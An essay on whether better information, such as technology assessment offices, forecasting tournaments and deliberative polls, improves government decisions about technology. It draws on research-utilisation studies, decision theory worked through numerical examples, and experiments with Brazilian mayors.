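# Does better information improve institutional decisions about technology?

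## What would count as information improving a decision

Legislatures, ministries and regulators have to make decisions about new technologies before anyone knows what they will do. Since the 1970s governments have tried to improve these decisions by paying for better information, such as studies by specialist offices, numerical forecasts, and surveys of citizens who have had time to learn about the issue. It is harder to tell whether the information improves the decisions than whether the information itself is good. The question keeps coming up. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports a new bill to revive the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress shut in 1995, so that lawmakers can cope with artificial intelligence. People have similar hopes for AI advisers, which are AI systems that supply forecasts, analysis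 or recommendations to people who keep the authority to decide. One hope is that they will help governments handle advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors.

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely effects and the policy options, done for people who must decide about it. The Office of Technology Assessment pioneered it in the 1970s. EPTA, a European network of offices that do this work for parliaments, now has 23 members. EPTA's *Organisational rules* describe several forms such an office can take, including a permanent parliamentary committee, a unit in the parliament's administration and an independent institute.

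In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for defined events, and the organisers score their accuracy once the outcomes are known. The best-known entrant is the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a tournament run by the US intelligence community's research agency in the 2010s.

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, question experts and discuss the issue in moderated groups. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988 to address "rational ignorance", the fact that a single citizen has little reason to spend time studying public questions. Stanford University counts more than 150 such polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions (*What is Deliberative Polling®?*), including a well-known series for electric utilities in Texas.

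### Five steps

Information improves a decision only if five things happen. Someone must produce it, and it must reach a person with authority over the decision. That person must believe it, and the belief must change what they decide. The new decision must also be better than the one they would otherwise have made.

A study can be good or influential without improving a decision. An office might produce an excellent study concluding that a new pesticide is riskier than its makers think, but publish it a month after the vote. *Use of Policy Information and Analysis in the Congress* (1981), by GAO, the audit agency that serves Congress, defines analysis as used when decision makers are aware of it as they decide. Even if the study arrives in time, the committee chair may distrust the office, or may trust it and vote as before because farmers in the district want the product. The chair may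 also change sides because of a study that later turns out to be wrong, in which case the information had a large effect and made things worse.

Most of the three institutions' evidence about themselves covers only part of this path. A tournament's accuracy scores measure the quality of the forecasts, not what happens afterwards. A deliberative poll measures how citizens with no authority over the matter change their minds. When South Koreans deliberated about unification in 2011, for example, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%, according to Stanford University, but this doesn't show whether any minister heard of the result. For the proposed new US office, the Federation of American Scientists says in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that the main difficulty is getting members of Congress to bring it their questions early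 and to keep coming back.

A survey of Canadian academics gives a rough idea of how much research reaches practitioners and how much influences their decisions. For *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) wrote to social scientists at 55 universities in early 1998 and asked what had become of their research over the previous five years. Of the 1,229 who gave usable answers, 868 said they had passed results on to the practitioners concerned. About 800 said that practitioners had read and understood the work, 630 that practitioners had cited it, and 534 that practitioners had tried to adopt it. There were 460 who said the research had influenced a choice or decision, and 412 who said it had been applied.

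These figures probably overstate how much the research was used, because they rely on scholars' own reports of what others did with their work, and an answer of "sometimes" counted as a yes. The questionnaire also had no question about whether decisions improved. The findings about causes are more useful. Contacts between researchers and users, such as joint committees and informal acquaintance, made it more likely that scholars passed on their results and that users read them, but had no detectable effect on later stages. Users' receptiveness mattered at every stage up to influence on a decision. A reform can therefore get research to more users without changing their decisions.

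### Three kinds of use

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who studied how officials use social research, argued that people who look for its effects usually look for the wrong thing. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, Weiss (1979) distinguished seven ways of thinking about use, but three kinds are enough for most purposes. Instrumental use means that information directly changes a particular decision. Conceptual use means that information slowly changes how people understand a problem, without settling any one decision. Political use means that people take up information to defend or attack a position they already hold.

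Most people who commission a study have instrumental use in mind, but Weiss thought it rare. It requires a well-defined decision, people with jurisdiction over it, and an issue that depends on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive before those people have made up their minds, and not conflict with strong political interests. She called it "wildly optimistic" to expect these conditions to coincide regularly. They sometimes do, and the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) gives the example of the US census, whose results translate by formula into seats in Congress. But the same volume treats such cases as exceptions, and cites an estimate that programmes backed by evidence made up less than 0.2% of non-military discretionary federal spending in 2011.

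Conceptual use is harder to see. An idea from research passes through journalists, advisers and informed members of the public until officials take it for granted, and by the time it shapes a law, nobody remembers the report it came from. Weiss believed that most social research has its influence in this way, so any advisory body that cannot point to a changed decision can claim this kind of influence instead. She also recognized that wrong and oversimplified ideas spread by the same route as sound ones, and suggested calling the result "endarkenment".

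In political use, officials decide first and then find evidence to support the decision. Agencies may also commission research to deflect criticism. Political use can still be valuable because, as the National Research Council points out, opponents find it harder to ignore evidence once somebody has put it into the argument. The different kinds of use can also overlap. Weiss (1989), in *Congressional committees as users of analysis*, interviewed committee staff in the US Congress and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage, but also took it seriously as a warning of problems and as guidance on particular issues. They gave it more weight when they knew the source, trusted it and understood its political motives. She saw little sign that analysis changed how the staff conceived of a problem, though she thought this might happen elsewhere and filter into Congress informally.

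The categories are hard to apply in practice. Outsiders cannot observe an official's reasoning, and officials themselves probably could not say which parts of a decision came from a report and which parts the report was only used to justify. A citation in a committee document is compatible with all three kinds of use, so counting citations, which is popular because it is easy, is a poor way to tell whether information changed anything.

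### Three standards for a better decision

Even when information clearly changed a decision, someone still has to judge whether the change was an improvement. Keren and de Bruin (2003) remark in *On the Assessment of Decision Quality* that it is often not obvious what makes a decision good. Three standards are in common use.

The first standard is process, meaning whether the people deciding looked at the alternatives, sought out evidence and considered what could go wrong. In principle, an observer can check this at the time. The second is whether the decision fit the decider's own goals, given what the decider knew. *Decision Quality Is a Preference-Sensitive Formative Concept*, a paper on medical choices, emphasizes that quality then depends on preferences, so the same operation can be a good decision for one patient and a bad one for another. This standard is harder to apply to a legislature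 than to a patient, because a legislature has several hundred members who want different things. GAO concluded in 1981 that political decisions in a democracy will never be very precise because the values behind them are imprecise.

The remaining standard is results, and it is the one most people care about. It is hard to apply because there is rarely a comparison case. A country regulates a technology once, with or without a given report, and nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Delay is especially hard to judge, since a product that never reached the market leaves no record of whether it would have been safe.

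The other reason is luck, which can make a sensible decision turn out badly or a reckless one turn out well. Decision theorists take this for granted, but people find it hard to act on. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, described to 20 students a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of patients. The students rated the quality of the physician's thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all such pairs in the experiment, the students rated the version with the good outcome higher 44% of the time and the version with the bad outcome higher 9% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the paper's other experiments found the same bias, with money gambles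 as well as medicine.

Results are still some evidence of how good a decision was. If someone judging a decision does not know what the decider knew, a disaster is some reason to suspect the decision was bad, and luck averages out over a long run of similar decisions. Weather forecasters and loan officers make many similar decisions, but a government deciding about a new class of technology usually makes only one.

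There is some evidence that the quality of a decision process can be used as a proxy for its results. Schafer and Crichlow (2002), in *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, studied 31 foreign policy decisions from 1975 to 1993 and asked 21 experts to rate how each had turned out. Better handling of information was associated with better outcomes, both for national interests and for the level of international conflict, while the situation the leaders faced mattered very little. However, the researchers scored the process from case studies, which historians usually write knowing the outcome, and the bias that Baron and Hershey found in students could easily affect historians too. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, had earlier looked for seven symptoms of defective decision-making in 19 crises, but new evidence soon showed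 that their sources on the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, were incomplete.

### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theory avoids the problem of luck by measuring the value of information in advance, as how much better one can expect to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding without it. In the simplest case, where the decision-maker cares only about the average result, this is the difference between two expected values. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* also describes measures for decision-makers who dislike risk, such as the most one should be willing to pay to learn the answer.

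Suppose, for example, that a regulator can approve a technology or delay it. Approval is worth +100 if the technology is safe and −200 if it is harmful, and delay is worth 0. If the chance of harm is 30%, approval has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10, which is higher than the value of delay, so the regulator approves. If the chance of harm is p, approval has an expected value of 100 − 300p, which is negative only when p exceeds one third.

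Now a forecasting team lowers the risk estimate from 30% to 20%. Approval now looks worth 40, which may well reassure the regulator, but the regulator was going to approve anyway, so the forecast is worth nothing here. If the forecast had beforehand been equally likely to come back as 20% or 40%, commissioning it would have been worth 10. All of that value would have come from the 40% case, in which the regulator avoids an approval with an expected value of −20.

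People do not seem to think this way instinctively. Baron and Hershey also asked their students about a physician who orders a test so inaccurate that the patient should be treated whatever the result. The average ratings for ordering the test were between 1.15 and 1.40, on the "correct" side of the scale.

Suppose instead that the regulator can order a safety test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, for safe and harmful technologies alike. The possible cases, with their probabilities, are these:

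| | Test clears it | Test warns |
|---|---|---|
| Technology is safe | 56% | 14% |
| Technology is harmful | 6% | 24% |

If the test clears the technology, the regulator approves, and these cases contribute 0.56 × 100 − 0.06 × 200 = 44 to the expected result. If the test warns, approval would contribute 0.14 × 100 − 0.24 × 200 = −34, so the regulator delays and gets 0. The expected result therefore rises from 10 to 44, a gain of 34. A perfect test would raise it to 70, so information about this risk can be worth at most 60.

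This calculation holds only if the regulator acts on the warning. If officials heed only half of the warnings, and ignore the rest at random, they take on half of that −34. The expected result drops to 27 and the gain falls to 17. In general, for a test that is right a share q of the time and officials who heed a share h of its warnings, the gain is h × (130q − 70), provided q is above about 54%; a less accurate test should not change the decision. A perfect test heeded half the time (a gain of 30) is therefore worth less than the 80% test heeded always. The results would be different if officials tended to ignore only the false alarms.

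The payoffs matter as much as the probabilities. A regulator who put the harm at −400 would approve only if the risk were below 20%, and would value the same forecasts and tests differently.

Forecasting tournaments instead measure accuracy, usually with the Brier score, which Brier (1950) proposed at the US Weather Bureau in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened and 30% to one that did not scores ((0.8 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)²) / 2 = 0.065. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

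A large gain in accuracy can help a decision less than a small one. If the technology in the example is in fact safe, moving the estimate of harm from 30% to 20% improves the Brier score from 0.09 to 0.04 but doesn't change the regulator's decision. Moving it from 34% to 32% improves the score only from about 0.116 to 0.102, but it changes the decision from delay to approval.

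## Three views of what information does in government

People who disagree about whether better information improves decisions often disagree about why governments decide badly. Some think officials do not know enough (the ignorance view). Others think officials mostly know what they want and use information to get it (the interests view). Still others think information can help, but only in an institution built to use it (the institutions view). Few people hold any of these views in a pure form, and several of the writers below fit partly into two.

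### Ignorance is the main obstacle

Members of the US Congress argued for this view in the years before they created the Office of Technology Assessment. In the early 1960s the executive branch was asking Congress to pay for large scientific programmes, and members did not feel able to judge them. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history by the Congressional Research Service, quotes several of their speeches. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, said in 1963 that members had to "take a great deal on faith", since they were not scientists and did not have the executive's resources. Senator Edward Bartlett said that when committees did seek expert advice, they often got it from the scientists who had conceived the programme and would spend the money. Even an honest witness in that position is unlikely to volunteer the best argument against the programme, and the committees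 had nobody of their own who could make it.

Bartlett proposed a science office for Congress in 1963, but Congress took nine years to create one. Emilio Daddario, whose House subcommittee spent much of that time looking for independent sources of advice, argued in 1970 that Congress could be an equal branch of government only if it had such sources. In the 1972 debate Charles Mosher said that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts. With better information, he said, members would ask agency witnesses sharper questions, demand more precise answers and propose better alternatives. The doubters worried about the cost of another bureaucracy and suggested giving the work to existing agencies, but neither point was an argument against Congress having the information.

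The Act Congress passed in 1972 required the new office to provide early indications of a technology's probable good and bad effects, which Congress was to treat as one factor in its deliberations. The office had to present its findings to the appropriate committees, but no committee had to respond. If ignorance is the main obstacle, the lack of a duty to respond matters little, because members who badly want to know something will read the findings.

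People still make the same argument. Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan* suggests that the office could have warned Congress about the risks of generative AI before ChatGPT came out, and that closing it left lawmakers "flying blind".

Advocates of forecasting are concerned with a different kind of ignorance. Officials who deal with foreign policy already receive a great deal of analysis, but much of it is vague, and hardly anyone checks later whether it was right. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who co-led the Good Judgment Project, has long argued that experts learn little from their mistakes when they can reinterpret their forecasts afterwards. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) starts from the point that every policy decision contains a forecast. A policymaker needs some idea of how things stand, what outcome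 would be better, and how much a policy would raise the chance of that outcome. If analysts state the chances as numbers and somebody checks them against what happened, the analysts can find out where they went wrong, and their readers can tell what they meant.

The second benefit is easy to underrate. When Ciocca and colleagues asked current and former officials what probability they would attach to "moderately likely", most answers fell between 50% and 75%. The US intelligence agencies have official definitions for such words, but the ranges are wide. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, and "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%. The regulator in the earlier example needed to know whether the risk of harm was above or below one third, and an analyst who calls harm "unlikely" could mean either.

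James Fishkin's point about rational ignorance extends the argument to citizens. Suppose a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $10,000 to that voter. Finding out which candidate is better is worth at most a tenth of a cent, so a sensible person will spend the time on something else. When millions of people do this, the electorate knows little about public questions, and politicians who follow the polls are following opinions that many respondents have barely thought about. A deliberative poll gives people a reason to learn something, because each person's view matters in a discussion group of a dozen or so. The sample's final opinions then give officials an idea of what the public would think if it had the same opportunity.

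All these people assume that somebody in the system wants to make a good decision and lacks the means. If that is right, the value-of-information calculation describes governments fairly well, and spending more on good information should improve decisions. They do not assume that information is enough. *Forecasting in Policymaking* (Spokojny, 2022), for instance, quotes a passage in which Tetlock presents forecasting as a complement to expert analysis, not a substitute for it.

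### Interests decide, and information serves them

The same speeches in Congress support a less flattering account, in which members wanted experts to help them compete with the executive for power. Miller told the 1963 hearing that members were not the executive's "rubber stamps", and Daddario wanted Congress to be an equal branch. An institution competing for power would want its own experts even if it did not expect to learn from them. According to Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), Congress wanted the office for power as well as for knowledge, when both parties wanted to check the president. John Gibbons, who directed the office from 1979, recalled that Congress had seen a threat to the balance of power.

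Information is also a source of power inside Congress. Curry (2011), in *Information Control*, points out that most ordinary members of the House have no time to study most of the bills they vote on, so they depend on party leaders and committee chairs to explain what the bills contain. This gives leaders some reason to keep members dependent on them.

In 1981, Martha Feldman and James March, two scholars of organisations, asked why organisations collect so much information that they never use. Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) sets out their reasoning. If people gathered information in order to choose well, they would gather it before choosing, use whatever was relevant, and read what they had before requesting more. In practice they often do the reverse, and "ask for reports and do not read them". One ordinary cause is that people can absorb only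 so much information. Another is that the staff who collect it are usually not the people who use it, so they tend to supply a lot of it. Decision-makers also know that critics will judge them afterwards, when any fact they failed to collect may look crucial, so collecting too much is safer than collecting too little.

Feldman and March gave two further reasons that matter more for governments. First, people with a stake in a decision send information that favours their side, so a sensible official discounts what arrives, including the parts that are true. Second, gathering information is symbolic. Modern organisations expect decisions to be rational, so an official who visibly gathers evidence looks competent and makes the decision look legitimate, whether or not anyone reads the evidence. A minister who announces a two-year study of a technology gets much of this benefit on the day of the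 announcement.

This is a problem for the ignorance view, which relies partly on officials' statements that they need to know more, because officials would say the same thing if they wanted to appear informed. But appearing informed has value only because people generally believe that informed decisions are better, and that belief presumably has some basis.

Even when people on both sides of a dispute study the evidence closely, they can remain as far apart as before. Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, attributes this to an "excess of objectivity". Nature is complicated and science studies it in many different ways, so each side can usually assemble a case from sound facts, without lying or doing bad research. For example, one argument for cutting greenhouse gas emissions is that it will reduce the damage from storms and floods, because emissions warm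 the planet and warming makes extreme weather worse. When Sarewitz was writing, climate models gave some support to the claim that warming makes extreme weather worse, while researchers who studied natural disasters had found that losses were rising mainly because of where people lived and how much they owned. Both groups could be right, but the first finding favours cutting emissions and the second favours better land use.

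Scientists' training can also influence which risks they take seriously. Oceanographers at the Scripps Institution wanted to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, but marine biologists feared the noise would hurt whales. The National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took this as permission to go ahead, and the biologists took it as support for their opposition. A similar split appeared after two ecologists reported in 2001 that genes from engineered maize had reached native Mexican varieties. A crop geneticist called the work worthless because of its laboratory methods. An ecologist who studied how genes spread between plants agreed that the methods had faults but thought the main finding was well supported.

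On the ignorance view, uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that research closes. Sarewitz thinks the size of the gap depends on how much is at stake. In 1985 US government seismologists gave a 95% chance that a moderate earthquake would strike near Parkfield, in rural California, by 1993. Few people lived there, and few had reason to challenge the figure, which the wider profession endorsed. The earthquake came in 2004. The stakes were much higher at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy wanted to bury nuclear waste. For years, the department's research had indicated that water flowed through the rock at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, slowly enough to meet the safety standard. Outside reviewers then pressed the department to dig a tunnel and take samples. Rock 300 metres down contained isotopes from atmospheric nuclear tests, so water had got there in less than fifty years.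 Seven outside experts then estimated the flow at between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. In 2002 the president and Congress moved ahead with the site anyway. Sarewitz thinks they did so because a party sympathetic to the nuclear industry had gained control of the decision.

Someone who holds the ignorance view could reply that the tunnel did what research should do, since it exposed an overconfident estimate. Another of the paper's examples is out of date. The paper says the official range for the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide had stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for over two decades despite much better models, but the UN's climate panel narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C in 2021. The narrower range does not refute the paper's more important claim, which is about what happens when people want different things.

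Sarewitz compares these disputes with the 2000 US presidential election, which came down to the count in Florida. The official margin was 537 votes, and more than 175,000 ballots were disputed. An unofficial newspaper recount later showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rule for a valid ballot. Even though the answer is a whole number, a panel of statisticians would have had to choose a rule to reach it, and each party would have known which rule it preferred. The courts settled the matter in 36 days, and most people accepted the result without agreeing about the true count.

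Sarewitz therefore concludes that people should first settle their conflict of values through politics, and that science can then help them reach the goals they have agreed on. He suggests, admittedly playfully, a "quiet period" during which anyone who makes a scientific claim in a public forum must also state their values and interests. Politicians who prefer to do nothing could then no longer say they are waiting for the next study. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that arguing about science in place of politics tends to exclude people without scientific credentials, even when their objections are good.

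Even if people agreed about values, timing would still be a problem. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described it in 1980 as a dilemma of control. While a technology is new, a government could change it easily but does not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, changing the technology has become slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling discuss the dilemma at length in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) separates it into assumptions about time, knowledge and power. The assumptions about power connect Collingridge to the interests view, because by the time anyone can see the harm, firms, workers and customers depend on the technology and will defend it. The early half of the dilemma comes from ignorance that no assessment office can remedy in time.

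Collingridge also distrusted the forecasts that planners use. Energy planners, for example, may assume high growth in demand because a shortage seems worse than a surplus. They build large power stations, consumers get used to plentiful supply, and demand grows as expected. The forecast would score well in a forecasting tournament, but it came true partly because the planners acted on it. Its accuracy doesn't show whether a different energy system would have been better.

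Collingridge's solution to the dilemma was to prefer technologies that are inexpensive to correct, which usually means small units, short lead times, low fixed costs and several options kept open. The earlier regulator example shows why this might work. In that example, approval had an expected value of 10, and a test that was right 80% of the time raised this to 44. Suppose there is no test, but the regulator can withdraw the technology when harm appears, so that a harmful technology causes a loss of 50 instead of 200. Approval is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 = 55, so the ability to reverse the decision is worth more than the test. But if withdrawal would be worse than living with the harm, the regulator will leave the technology in place, and discovering the harm is worth nothing.

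Interests also affect how experts behave. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, Bimber argues that whether experts who work close to politicians become partisan depends on the structure of the institution they serve. Advisers with a single master, such as a president, do well by being useful to that master. The Office of Technology Assessment had many masters, since its board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and any committee chair could ask it for a study. Helping one side win a fight would have made enemies of other people who controlled its budget. It therefore stayed neutral, which Bimber sees as a strategy for survival as much as a professional ideal.

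The office refused to endorse legislative proposals and won a good reputation in both parties, but Cato Unbound notes that it also failed to build a constituency that would fight for it when Congress cut budgets in 1995. A historian writing that year warned that an office which avoids controversy "risks becoming invisible". If this is right, experts who are believed by all sides will tend not to be especially needed by any of them.

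Esterling, however, argues in *The Political Economy of Expertise* that interest groups can encourage Congress to assess research and adopt better-informed policies. A group has good reason to draw legislators' attention to strong research that supports its preferred policy.

### Information helps when an institution is built to use it

*Is Congress Getting the S&T Analysis It Needs?* (2006), a report from the American Institute of Physics, describes a July 2006 House science committee hearing on that question. Rush Holt, a Democratic member who wanted to revive the technology assessment office, said Congress had plenty of information but lacked the ability to judge how valid and useful it was. The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, replied that in many cases Congress had sound analysis but lacked the political will to act on it. Dana Rohrabacher preferred to have experts from both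 sides argue in front of members. Al Teich, from a scientific society, answered that the many competing sources were part of the problem.

Boehlert's remark fits the interests view. Holt and Teich were closer to the institutions view, which starts from the fact that a legislature is an organisation that has to process information before it can act on it. Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) divide this work into acquiring, synthesising, distributing and using information. They agree that polarisation has made Congress work worse, but think the solution lies in addressing a broader problem, the capacity of its committees to process information. Sending more reports to a committee that has lost this capacity will not restore it.

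Daft and Lengel, in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty, where people lack facts, from equivocality, where they interpret the situation in conflicting ways. Legislators may have all the facts about a gene-edited crop and still disagree about whether it is a question of food safety, trade or the future of small farms. Discussion might settle this disagreement, though more data will not, and organisations can be better or worse at arranging that discussion. Sarewitz is less hopeful that government advisers can solve the problem.

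*Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), by David Cash and colleagues, gives the best-known account of what makes information effective. It argues that information is likely to influence a public issue to the extent that the people involved see it as salient, credible and legitimate. Salient information is relevant to the choices these people face. Credible information has adequate evidence and arguments behind it. Legitimate information comes from a process that is fair, unbiased and respectful of people with different values. A national climate forecast may be credible but not salient to a farmer deciding what to plant in one valley. An industry's study of its own product may be salient and scientifically adequate, but opponents who had no part in it may not accept it as legitimate.

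These qualities can conflict. A long review makes a study more credible but may finish after the vote. Involving more interested parties can make the process fairer but lead some scientists to suspect that the results are a compromise. For example, Peter Blair of the National Academy of Sciences told the 2006 hearing that the Academy's committees of volunteer experts take a long time to agree on recommendations. He said the process is less suited to laying out the consequences of alternative policies, especially where these involve value judgements.

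Cash and colleagues therefore emphasise the organisations that stand between experts and decision-makers. Such an organisation has to keep the two groups talking, translate between their vocabularies and mediate when they want different things, and it does this best when it answers to both. Congress left this kind of work out of the 1972 Act, which required the office to deliver its findings but did not require anyone to do anything with them. One difficulty with the theory is that all three conditions describe how information appears to its audience, so a study can satisfy them and still be wrong.

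Rules can make information more believable without changing its content. Karty (2001), in *Influence and information in U.S. bureaucracy*, argues that requiring balanced membership makes a federal advisory committee more credible, and makes officials less likely to dismiss important information as "cheap talk", a game theory term for a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender. If everyone on a committee comes from an industry that wants a product approved, the committee may call it safe whatever the evidence, and a regulator who knows this learns nothing from that claim. The regulator has good reason to believe a warning signed by the industry's representatives, because they would have preferred not to sign it.

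Dan Spokojny, of the foreign policy reform group fp21, applies the same kind of criticism to forecasting. He says many advocates have a "supply-side" theory, in which policymakers will use accurate forecasts once somebody publishes them. Spokojny doubts this because officials already have ways of thinking about a problem, and a somewhat more precise probability will rarely change those. Officials can also pick the forecasts they like, and they learn nothing about their own judgement from forecasts that other people made.

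Spokojny describes four ways to connect forecasts to policy. The least disruptive is to publish forecasts and hope that officials read them. An early warning system goes a little further by directing officials' attention to a particular danger, such as mass killing, without telling them how to respond. In the third approach, forecasters estimate how likely each policy option is to succeed. Officials would then have to say what success means, which would be useful even if they ignored the estimates, but they may well resent the interference. The most ambitious approach would turn every factual claim behind a proposal into a forecasting question. A plan to send weapons to Ukraine, for instance, works only if the weapons arrive, soldiers learn to use them, enough reach the battlefield, and so on through six steps to victory. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole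 plan has a 26% chance of working, which is lower than most people would guess from reading the steps.

Nobody had shown that any of this would work, and Spokojny admits that forecasting might be more of a parlour game than a way to improve policy. Ciocca and colleagues are more confident, but they warn that creating a forecasting platform is not enough. Their interviewees wanted forecasts included in regular intelligence briefings, and thought analysts who disagreed with a forecast should have to explain why. This requirement would make forecasts harder to ignore without forcing anyone to accept them.

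### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations at each of the five steps between producing information and improving a decision.

| Step | Ignorance view | Interests view | Institutions view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone produces it | Good information is scarce, and money for experts, forecasts or polls produces more of it | Information is plentiful on contested subjects, because each side pays for its own | Information is plentiful, but little of it fits the choices officials face |
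| It reaches someone with authority | Officials seek it out once it exists in a clear form | Leaders and advocates pass on what helps them | It arrives if staff, timing and routine bring it to the right person |
| That person believes it | Belief follows the quality of the evidence and the source's record | Belief follows the official's side, and distrust of opponents covers the rest | Belief depends on whether the process looks competent and fair |
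| It changes the decision | Often, since officials were unsure what to do | Rarely, unless the stakes are low or the information helps a powerful group | When somebody has to consider it before the decision |
| The decision is better | Usually, because it fits the facts better | People with different values will not agree that it is | When officials also check results and can correct mistakes |

Many observations fit all three views. If a legislature ignores a good report, someone with the ignorance view can say that the report was unclear, someone with the interests view that it offended a powerful industry, and someone with the institutions view that no committee had a place for it in its process. A case where the legislature follows the report is just as ambiguous, since the legislature may have used it only to justify a decision it had already made.

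Comparisons are more informative. If ignorance is the main obstacle, information should have its largest effect where officials know least. If interests are the main obstacle, the effect should shrink as the stakes rise, even when officials know little. If institutions matter most, the same information should have different effects in places with different procedures, even when the political stakes are similar.

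In the earlier arithmetic, the regulator's gain depends on both the accuracy of the test and how often officials heed its warnings. If the test is right 80% of the time and officials heed half the warnings, the gain is 17. Raising the test's accuracy to 90% increases the gain to 23.5, while getting officials to heed three quarters of the warnings from the old test increases it to 25.5. But if officials heed only one warning in ten, even a perfect test yields a gain of just 6. The interests view is more pessimistic still, because it implies that officials ignore the warnings that would hurt their allies, rather than a random share. These may be the warnings about the largest and most profitable technologies.

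### The cruxes

The ignorance view holds only if officials update, meaning that they change their beliefs when they see good evidence. Feldman and March would expect little updating, since officials who do not read a report cannot learn from it. Sarewitz's argument depends less on whether officials update, because an official could accept a new fact and then find another that supports the old position. Officials who update on a subject in which they have no stake may behave differently when the evidence threatens something they have promised to voters.

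An official who is persuaded by new information may still be unable to change the policy. Party leaders, budgets, courts and voters all limit what one person can do, and a minister may privately accept a finding but publicly vote against it. Surveys of officials' opinions therefore cannot show whether information changes what they do. That requires a record of their actions, preferably compared with that of similar officials who did not receive the information. The interests view predicts a large gap between belief and action. The institutions view allows for the same gap but predicts that it will narrow when someone with authority has a duty to respond.

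Even a change of policy may not be an improvement. When people share a goal, more accurate information should usually help them reach it. But a legislature that exaggerates both the benefits and the dangers of a technology may strike roughly the right balance, and a study that corrects only one of these errors can make its decision worse. When people have different goals, a new policy that one group regards as progress may be a defeat for another. Collingridge would add that a government that acts confidently on an early forecast may commit itself to a technology it cannot later change, so keeping the ability to change course could matter more than being well informed.

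The remaining disagreement is about whether institutional design can fix these failures. Supporters of the institutions view can be too quick to blame every failure on poor design, which would make their view impossible to refute. They need to say in advance which features matter, such as a balanced board or a duty to respond, and then compare institutions with and without them. Supporters of the interests view can reply that even if these features work, powerful people choose the design and can abolish it when it becomes inconvenient. A design that improves decisions about uncontroversial technologies but fails whenever large interests are at stake would support that reply. If a design keeps working under political pressure and survives a change of government, that would be strong evidence against it.

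## Do officials change their minds and policies when given evidence?

Researchers can test how evidence affects officials by giving it to a randomly selected group and comparing that group with officials who did not receive it. The history of a single decision lacks this comparison. Since the mid-2010s, economists and political scientists have run these experiments on mayors, councillors, aid officials and security officials. Hardly any of the experiments concern technology, but they directly test whether officials change their minds, and in some of them researchers followed policies for years afterwards.

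### Mayors in Brazil

Brazil suits this kind of research because its 5,570 municipalities each have an elected mayor who can make many decisions alone. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with the national confederation of municipalities to run two experiments covering 2,150 municipalities in total.

The first measured how much officials valued research and how far it changed their views. The participants were 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, at the confederation's meetings in 2017 and 2018. The researchers asked each official how much a programme for young children would improve the children's cognitive skills if the official's municipality ran it. They then offered to sell the official the result of a real randomised trial, a study in which researchers choose at random who takes part in a programme. Each official had 100 lottery tickets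 for a trip to the United States and could bid some of them for the result. A random draw set the price, so nobody gained by bidding more or less than the result was worth to them.

On average the officials bid 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% bid something. They bid about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, but their bids did not seem to depend on whether a study came from a rich or a poor country. The officials were, in a sense, bidding their own money, so the results do not show that a mayor would spend municipal money on research.

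Officials who saw a study's result moved their own estimates about a third of the way towards it. Someone who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (about what two extra years of high school add in Brazil), then learned that a study had found 0.1, would typically end up at 0.3. How far a person should move depends on how sure they were and how precise the study is. The right weight to put on the study is V / (V + S), where V is the variance of the person's own estimate and S is the variance of the study's. The researchers did not measure how sure the officials were, so they could not tell whether a third was too much or too little.

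The officials knew that bigger samples are better, but they greatly underestimated how much better. A study in Colombia had a sample of 1,420 and a similar one in Jamaica had 130, so the Colombian study should have counted about 11 times as much as the Jamaican one, relative to an official's own opinion. It counted only 1.8 times as much.

Officials also varied widely around the average. About 28% did not change their answers, 15% moved away from the study's result and 13% overshot it. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, since officials could answer only in steps of 0.1.

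Giving new evidence a weight of one third can change a decision when the original estimate is close to the threshold. The regulator in the earlier example put the risk of harm at 30% and would delay above one third. If the regulator gives a new study a third of the weight, the decision changes only if the study's estimate of the risk is above 40%.

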